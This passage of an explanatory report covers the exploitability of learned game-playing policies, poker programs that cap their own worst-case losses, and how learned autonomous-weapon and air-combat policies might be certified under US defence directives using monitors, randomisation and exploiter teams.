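Freihaut and colleagues prove that the amount of data needed depends on how much more often some opponent could bring about a situation than it appears in the records. In some games, no amount of data is enough if an opponent can reach a situation that never appears in the records. Asking the expert what to do in new situations solves the problem. Their algorithm needs a number of questions proportional to 1/ε² to get within ε of an equilibrium, where the best earlier method needed 1/ε⁸, so halving ε takes 4 times as many questions instead of 256 times as many.

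Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr (2026), in *Matching Multiple Experts*, looked for conditions under which a small copying error implies low exploitability. They show that a copy can exactly match how often the expert visits each situation and takes each action, yet still be highly exploitable if the expert leaves some situations unvisited. They also show that computing the smallest exploitability compatible with a given copying error is PPAD-hard, which means it is at least as hard as finding an equilibrium in a general two-player game. Nobody knows an efficient method for that problem.

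They do prove an upper bound for experts whose policies are dominant, meaning that they do at least as well as any alternative whatever the other players do. With n players and a copying error of ε, no player can gain more than

2nε / (1 − γ)²

Here γ is the discount factor, which multiplies a reward's value for each step of delay, and ε measures how far the copy's action probabilities are from the expert's, averaged over the situations the expert visits.

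Suppose two players earn between −1 and 1 per step and γ is 0.99, so that roughly the next 100 steps matter. With ε at 0.01, the formula gives a limit of 400, although no gain can exceed 200. Reducing the limit to 10 requires an ε of 0.00025. The bound also requires the expert to have a dominant policy, which excludes games where good play requires randomising, such as rock-paper-scissors and poker.

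Bergerault and colleagues extend the formula to other games by adding a term for how far a player's best response can shift when the other players' policies change slightly. In the worst games, a tiny change produces a completely different best response, so the bound guarantees nothing. Rewarding policies for spreading probability across actions, as an entropy bonus does, tends to make best responses shift more smoothly.

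### Policies that cap their own exploitability

Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, built a program that profits from flawed opponents but departs from equilibrium only as far as a fixed exploitability budget allows. In Leduc poker the budget was 0.15 chips per hand. The program starts with an equilibrium policy and adjusts it at set points during a match:

1. It counts the opponent's actions and flags those whose frequency differs from equilibrium play by more than chance can explain.
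2. It builds a cautious model of the opponent that includes only the flagged habits.
3. It computes a counter-policy against an opponent who follows the model with some probability and otherwise plays freely.
4. It calculates an exact best response to the complete counter-policy. If the result is within the budget, the program starts using the counter-policy. If not, it tries a more cautious one.

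The guarantee depends only on the last step. In a zero-sum game the opponent's winnings are the program's losses, and the calculation gives the most that any opponent could win. A wrong model can therefore reduce the program's profit, but it cannot push the expected loss beyond the budget, even against an opponent who knows the policy and changes tactics every hand. The budget limits only the average loss, so the program can still lose more during a run of bad cards.

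Li and Huang tested the method against 24 flawed opponents in matches of 800 hands. For each method, the table gives the average profit per hand above the value of the game late in the match, and the largest exploitability of any policy the method used.

| Method | Profit per hand | Largest exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Exact best response to a fully known opponent | 1.169 | 6.11 |
| Best response to the model in half of hands, equilibrium in the rest | 0.227 | 2.04 |
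| Capped counter-policy | 0.209 | 0.1496 |

The half-and-half mixture used the same model of the opponent and earned slightly more, but its exploitability was nearly 14 times the budget. A best response to a model can be exploitable for about 4 chips per hand, and playing it in half of the hands only halves that. The capped program earned almost as much because its counter-policy allowed, at every decision, for the model being wrong.

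Under the cap, the program still missed most of the possible profit. It made a clear profit from only 13 of the 24 opponents. The other 11 mostly made small errors spread over many decisions, and 800 hands rarely gave enough evidence to confirm any of those errors.

Li and Huang tested the guarantee against opponents that adapted to the program, including one that computed a new best response whenever the program changed its policy. The program's worst expected loss against this opponent was 0.0633 chips per hand, exactly the limit calculated for the policy it was using. Without a budget, it lost an average of 1.79 chips per hand. They also audited 36,000 hands across Leduc, a larger version of Leduc and liar's dice, and found no violations. Since the guarantee follows from arithmetic, the audit mainly tests whether the code implements it correctly. One small gap remains because the program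 measures losses against an approximate value of the game, and any error in that value adds to the budget.

The exact check took about 3 milliseconds in Leduc poker, while computing each counter-policy took nearly 7 seconds. In limit hold'em the check takes far too long to repeat during a match, and in no-limit hold'em nobody can run it.

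## Could a learned weapon policy be certified?

The Leduc poker program could check its worst case because the rules of the game list every card and bet. Nobody has such a list for air combat, so a certificate for a weapon would rest partly on assumptions about the enemy. The authorities who approve weapons would decide how strong the certificate has to be.

### What the rules require

The United States adopted its first policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, in 2012. The revised version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), covers several kinds of systems, including weapons that can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Developers must test such a weapon until they have "sufficient confidence" that it will work as anticipated "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures".

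An adaptive adversary is like a best responder limited to countermeasures that somebody judges realistic. The directive gives no test for realism and no figure for sufficient confidence. It also does not require zero exploitability. Its glossary counts jamming, decoys and other enemy countermeasures among the causes of failure, but defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still carrying out the mission.

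The Department of Defense's 2012 wording was firmer, calling for measures that "will ensure" performance against adaptive adversaries. Scharre (2023), of the Washington think tank CNAS, called the newer wording, "sufficient confidence", a softer requirement. It is also more realistic, since no programme of tests could ensure success against every enemy who adapts.

Allied guidance is more general. NATO's 2021 principles for military AI call for testing of safety, security and robustness within a system's stated uses. The British Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy requires AI systems to be demonstrably reliable, robust and secure, but neither document mentions exploitability.

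In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and annual reviews after that. It also gave officials 120 days to submit standard methods for testing national security AI. The memorandum defines robustness as maintaining a level of performance "under a variety of circumstances", including outside intended operating conditions. KataGo could meet that definition, because it played superbly in a huge variety of positions, yet it lost to the ring attack. The update was due in early September 2026, so anyone who cites the directive in a certificate has to say which version they mean.

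The Department of Defense normally requires senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon twice, before formal development and before fielding. It exempts some weapons from this review, though not from testing. The exemptions include operator-supervised systems that defend bases or crewed ships against saturation attacks. An enemy chooses the numbers, timing and direction of a saturation attack to overwhelm the defence, so worst-case behaviour matters a great deal for these weapons.

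### Learned policies in air combat

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the AlphaDogfight Trials in 2020. Eight teams built programs for simulated gun fights between two F-16s. The programs fought opponents that the organisers had written, then one another. The winner, built by Heron Systems, beat an experienced F-16 pilot in all five fights.

Five straight wins are weak evidence even of how the program would do against that one pilot. A program that lost 45 per cent of its fights against the pilot would still win five in a row about one time in 20. The pilot also had only those five fights to find a weakness, far less practice than KataGo's exploiter had.

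Lockheed Martin's program, PHANG-MAN, came second. It switched between low-level policies that had learned different styles of fighting. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021) describes tests of these policies against scripted opponents and PHANG-MAN's own earlier generations. A conservative shooter averaged 28 wins against aggressive opponents and 22 against defensive ones, while an aggressive shooter averaged 19 and 22. The opponent's style affected the results, but the conservative shooter did at least as well as the aggressive one against both styles, so these averages do not show a cycle.

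*A Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework for 6-DOF UCAV Air-to-Air Combat* (2022) describes a dogfighting policy trained by fictitious self-play over three generations. Later generations beat earlier ones, and each took more training than the last. Three policies can form at most one three-way cycle, and policies that descend from one another tend to form a hierarchy anyway, as Cebra and Strang's work predicts.

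Some air-combat research borrows the idea of a league. In *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), simulated F-16s and A-4s learn in four stages. Their opponents pursue random targets in the first stage and attack the learner in the second. In the third, the learner fights itself, and in the fourth it fights policies drawn at random from the third. The paper calls the fourth stage league-play, but it is closer to fictitious play because it has no exploiters, which AlphaStar's league used to find weaknesses.

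The tests of PHANG-MAN and the three generations used fixed opponents, so they do not show how the policies would do against an opponent trained to beat them. There is no well-known attack on an air-combat policy comparable to the one on KataGo. The closest test of a learned duelling policy is Ding's in Street Fighter II, where new exploiters beat even the league's best policy almost every time. *FightLadder* (2024), which reports the same experiments, concludes that league training can still help, but the gain was only a few percentage points.

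DARPA's Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme moved the work to real aircraft. Between December 2022 and September 2023, learned policies flew the X-62A, a modified F-16, on 21 test flights that included close-range dogfights against a crewed F-16. DARPA reported that the safety pilots on board never had to take over during the dogfights. This is good evidence that a learned policy can fly safely near another aircraft under training rules. DARPA did not say which aircraft won, but even those results would reveal little about the policy's worst case, because they would come from a few flights against cooperative test pilots.

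### The claim a certificate would make

A certificate for a policy like these might read as follows, with invented numbers:

> Version 4.2 of this policy, flying this type of aircraft, loses the aircraft in at most 8 per cent of engagements that start in the listed conditions and last at most 60 seconds. The limit holds against any single opponent that has the listed aircraft, weapons, jammers and sensors, even one that knows everything about the policy except its future random choices. The evidence supports the limit with 95 per cent confidence if the simulator is accurate to the stated tolerance.

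The wording limits the worst-case loss instead of exploitability, because exploitability counts only the losses that better play would have avoided. Suppose a slow drone faces a fast interceptor, and even perfect play would lose the drone in 70 per cent of engagements. A policy that loses it in 75 per cent against the worst opponent has an exploitability of only 5 percentage points, so it is close to the best possible policy for that drone. But a commander deciding whether to send the drone needs to know that it could be lost in 75 per cent of engagements.

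The 95 per cent accounts only for luck in the tests, not for the possibility that the enemy has something the list omits. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of this, and that the policy might then lose every time. The overall limit becomes 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 100, or 17.2 per cent. Even a proof that cut the 8 to 0 would leave a limit of 10 per cent. Once the proof is reasonably tight, better intelligence about the enemy would lower the limit more than further work on the proof.

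### Equipment the list leaves out

A certificate can be correct and still be useless against an opponent with even one option it doesn't cover. The four-action poker program was hard to exploit with those four actions, but it lost heavily to a simple opponent with more bet sizes. A pursuing aircraft that is faster than the proof assumes can catch even a perfect evader from a distance certified as safe.

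Enemies can also change what the policy perceives. A jammer or a decoy alters the radar picture a weapon's policy acts on, whereas a poker opponent can't change how a player's cards look. The certificate's list therefore has to include limits on deception, such as how many false targets the enemy can create at once and how far it can shift a satellite position fix. These limits are harder to estimate than an aircraft's top speed, because an enemy can change a jammer's software overnight.

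The Department of Defense ties approval to assumptions about the enemy. A modified weapon needs a new senior review if the countermeasures expected against it differ substantially from those already reviewed. The department also requires monitoring for changes in the operating environment that call for more tests. A written list of assumed enemy actions would make both rules easier to apply, since officials could compare new intelligence with it.

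The policy that flies the aircraft may also be only a small part of the weapon. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, discusses treating the whole kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. A certificate for the manoeuvring policy would not cover the software that chose the target.

### What the enemy wants

A limit that holds for every policy the enemy could follow doesn't depend on the enemy's motives, so it still holds even though wars are not zero-sum. It may be too pessimistic, since most pilots also want to get home. The greater danger is that the certificate limits the wrong quantity.

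Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) raised an example in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that objected to a rapid update of Directive 3000.09 and asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) quotes his warning that an incident of friendly fire or civilian harm could cause the United States to lose access to bases or airspace in allied countries. This gives an enemy a reason to cause such an incident by manipulating "hastily fielded systems". An enemy with this aim would be willing to lose every dogfight, so a certificate about aircraft losses would remain true even if the enemy succeeded.

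Combining all harms in one score does not solve the problem. Suppose losing the aircraft counts as 1 point, firing at a civilian aircraft counts as 10, and the certificate limits the average loss to 0.1 points per engagement. The limit allows one shot at a civilian aircraft in every 100 engagements. Separate limits for each harm are safer, but each harm has its own worst opponent, so testers need to train separate exploiters.

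Money can matter as much as survival. The Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command whose mission statement includes "winning the cost exchange", according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). Suppose an interceptor missile costs $100,000 and a decoy costs $1,000. A policy that fires at everything suspicious may never lose the base it defends, but it will spend 100 times as much as the attacker on each decoy. An exploiter trained only to destroy the base would miss this weakness.

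Both sides may also want to avoid some outcomes, such as a border incident that grows into a war. In the game of Chicken, the policy with the best guaranteed score is to stop every time, which earns 0 whatever the other driver does. The other driver will soon learn to go every time. A border force chosen only to minimise its worst-case losses might likewise never resist. The directive's glossary excludes one version of this, since its definition of minimising failure does not mean "never engaging targets".

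### Allies, civilians and several enemies

A proof that limits how much one opponent can exploit a policy does not cover two opponents. Checkers can treat all the enemies as a single player who sees everything any of them sees, which gives a valid but looser limit. The certificate still has to state the largest number of enemy aircraft it covers.

Civilians are harder to model. If the checker lets the enemy control them, almost no policy that ever fires can pass, because the enemy could steer an airliner into the path of any missile. If the checker assumes that civilians follow recorded traffic patterns, the proof no longer applies when the enemy hides among them. A compromise is to model civilian movements from records and let the enemy choose where and when the fight takes place. The limit would then account for an enemy who picks the busiest air corridor in the records.

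How well any of this works depends on the setting. In *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026), a former Ranger platoon leader argues that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, over open ocean or in structured airspace, but not in close combat on the ground. A child crouched by a road could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. In close combat, then, nobody can write down who the players are or what they are doing, as a certificate would require.

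### Capture and secrecy

A best response is chosen with full knowledge of the policy, so a limit that holds against every opponent still holds if an enemy captures the weapon. Cryptographers have also long designed for capture. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher must remain safe even if the enemy obtains the system.

A policy that relies on the enemy's ignorance is in more danger. An enemy that captures a copy has what KataGo's attackers had, a frozen opponent to practise against without limit. If one sortie in 100 leaves behind an aircraft with its software intact, the enemy has a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one copy within 100 sorties. Encrypted or self-erasing memory would lower this chance. But the ring attack also beat programs that nobody had copied, so an enemy might learn enough to beat the policy by practising against a similar one of its own.

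A weakness found in one copy of a policy may expose a whole fleet. In the 2025 air-combat work, all F-16s share the same policies, and so do all A-4s. This is a sensible way to train, but it gives every aircraft of one type the same weaknesses.

Secrecy does delay exploitation, and the Pentagon is strict about it. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had gone through senior review. This makes it hard for outsiders to check a certificate, leaving them with little more than the developer's word. Congress could do some of the checking. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes a defence bill that would make the Pentagon report incidents with autonomous weapons and share details of its AI safety testing with lawmakers.

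Part of the certificate needs to stay secret. If it assumes that enemy missiles fly no faster than Mach 4, an enemy who reads it learns that the proof does not cover faster missiles. The best people to check the certificate are therefore those who have security clearances and do not work for the developer.

### Predictable behaviour

If a policy always responds in the same way, an enemy can reuse any tactic that beats it. Suppose a drone has to turn sharply left or right to avoid a missile, and the enemy has to guess which. The table gives made-up probabilities that the missile hits.

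| | Drone breaks left | Drone breaks right |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy expects left | 90% | 20% |
| Enemy expects right | 40% | 80% |

An enemy who knows that the drone always breaks left hits it 90 per cent of the time. Always breaking right lowers that to 80 per cent. If the drone breaks left with probability 6/11, the enemy hits it about 58 per cent of the time whichever way it guesses. Randomising needs no extra hardware and saves more than a fifth of the drones that the best predictable policy would lose.

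The drone needs to draw its random choice from fresh physical noise. If the choice comes from a number generator that starts from a stored value, an enemy with a captured drone can predict it. The drone also needs to draw again for each engagement, because a force that chose one direction each morning would reveal it in its first engagement of the day.

A weapon that randomises can still meet the rule that weapons should function as anticipated, because testers can anticipate the probabilities and developers can confine the randomness to choices where every option is lawful and safe, such as which way to turn. The check on whether a target is legitimate should not be random. Randomising also means that testing takes more trials, with about 1,000 needed to estimate a hit rate of 58 per cent to within three percentage points. The aircraft should record its random draws so that investigators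 can reconstruct an accident.

### Updates

A proof about one set of network weights does not apply to the next set. Even a change in computing time can matter, as it did for one of the poker programs that played Slumbot.

Military software changes quickly. DARPA reported more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software during the 21 flights of the X-62A. The Department of Defense requires tests to confirm that developers can rapidly reprogram a weapon's algorithms. Any change made after the initial operational tests requires further testing to make sure it has not degraded critical safety features. A retrained policy could pass all of these safety tests and still have a new tactical weakness.

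Frequent updates can also protect a policy, as they did when an exploiter trained against an early KataGo played later versions. This helps the defender only if it can check each new version before the enemy can attack it. The search that beat KataGo took 2,223 GPU-days. A search of that size would take 500 GPUs about four and a half days, which is practical for monthly updates but hardly for daily ones.

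### Certifying a few seconds

Given these problems, a developer might certify only the last few seconds of an engagement. They have few variables and little time for surprises, so engineers can often treat them as a pursuit game. Missile designers already use a related idea, the no-escape zone, which is a backward reachable set made up of the states from which no manoeuvre within the target's limits can avoid a hit.

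Short engagements also limit how much an inaccurate simulator can weaken the guarantee. Suppose a policy makes ten decisions a second, and at each one there is at most a 1 in 1,000 chance that the real outcome differs from the simulator's prediction. Over ten seconds, the true loss rate can exceed the certified rate by up to 9.5 percentage points. Over two minutes, the gap can reach 70 points, so the certificate guarantees almost nothing.

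Short proofs can be joined to cover a longer fight, but their limits add up. Twelve five-second limits of 2 per cent each give a limit of 24 per cent for a minute. Each segment also has to end inside the starting conditions of the next, whatever the opponent does to prevent it. An aircraft can still escape a missile with a proved no-escape zone by staying outside that zone, and the manoeuvring that decides who enters whose zone is the part of the fight with the most room for feints and hidden information.

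### Safety limits around an unproved policy

Developers can also prove that a simple monitor is correct and let it override the unproved policy. F-16s already carry a system of this kind, which takes control and pulls up when it calculates that the aircraft is about to hit the ground, whatever the cause of the dive.

Suppose a drone must stay inside a boundary. It flies at up to 50 metres per second and can brake at 10 metres per second squared, so stopping takes 50² / (2 × 10) = 125 metres. A reaction delay of 0.2 seconds adds 10 metres, and an error of up to 15 metres in the drone's estimated position brings the total to 150. If the monitor makes the drone brake whenever it appears to be within 150 metres of the boundary, the drone never crosses, whatever the network outputs. Engineers can check this proof by hand, and it remains valid after every update to the network.

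A monitor of this kind fits the directive unusually well because the Department of Defense requires a weapon to complete its engagements within a set time and area, and otherwise to stop or ask an operator. *Trump’s AI mandate*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece on the 2026 revision, argues in its headline that hard-coding human control will achieve more than defining killer robots.

The proof still relies on assumptions that an enemy can undermine. If false satellite signals shift the drone's estimated position by 500 metres in the wrong direction, the drone can end up 485 metres beyond the boundary. An opponent who knows that the drone must turn back at the boundary can also wait just outside and attack as it slows down, so the monitor may make the drone easier to shoot down even though it limits where the drone can do harm.

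### Exploiter teams with a stated budget

For the middle of a fight, where proofs fail, the best available evidence is a serious but unsuccessful attempt to beat the policy. Bighashdel and colleagues describe an earlier term for policies that survive such an attempt, "resource-bounded Nash equilibrium", which they explain as "with these resources, we did not refute that this is an NE". A standing exploiter team could report its results in this form, giving its computing time, its methods, its access to the policy and the most any exploiter won.

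The value of such a report depends on the exploiter team's budget. If the teams that attacked KataGo's defended versions had stopped much earlier, they might have reported that the program was safe. An exploiter team should use several methods and assume that an enemy state can spend more than a university laboratory.

Developers can test the team with planted weaknesses, as they would a single exploiter. If the team finds 20 out of 20, they can be 95 per cent confident that it would find at least 86 per cent of weaknesses of this kind. That result doesn't cover kinds of weakness that developers don't think to plant, and before 2022 no one testing a Go program would have planted one involving rings.

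An exploiter report also needs an expiry date, because attack methods improve and a search budget that was enough in one year may be too small two years later. The yearly review that the White House ordered for the directive would be a good time to repeat the search.

### Whether narrower certificates are enough

The directive requires acceptable risk, and a combination of a proved boundary, randomised manoeuvres and a well-funded exploiter team could plausibly meet that standard for some weapons. The White House also wants faster adoption, and requiring a full worst-case proof would almost completely stop it. Supporters of certifying on this basis can add that no air force has a certificate for its human pilots, who also make predictable mistakes. Ramos describes one such mistake in Afghanistan in 2009, when Ramos authorised fire on the wrong position, relying on radio intercepts, snipers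 and a machine-gun team that all agreed, and two Rangers were wounded.

The comparison with people is limited because pilots differ from one another. An enemy who works out how to beat one pilot learns only a little about the rest, but a method that beats one copy of a policy works against every copy. If each of 50 drones had an independent 8 per cent chance of loss, a force that sent them all would expect to lose four and would almost never lose 25. If the drones share a weakness that the exploiter team missed, the enemy could shoot down all 50 on the day it discovers that weakness.

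Critics find narrow certificates misleading for different reasons. Gallego worries about compressed testing, because any policy can look acceptable against a small exploiter budget and a short list of countermeasures. Tseng and colleagues' results support this worry, because each defended Go program passed some tests before a new exploiter beat it. Ramos makes a more basic objection, that ground combat requires judgement that more data and computing power will not supply. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, who wrote parts of the defence bill, told NOTUS that "Lethal decisions require a conscience, not just an algorithm", an objection that no limit on losses would answer.

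The dispute is narrower for weapons that shoot only at other machines. An interceptor that defends a ship against missiles over open sea has few civilians to avoid, its engagements last seconds, and the enemy's equipment has known physical limits. Its developers could prove many of the properties that matter, and for most of the rest they could state the exploiter budget they had tested the policy against. The interceptor would still be vulnerable to attacks whose size or composition the certificate doesn't cover. A certificate for 20 incoming missiles gives no guarantee against 21, and an enemy who learns the number will send more.
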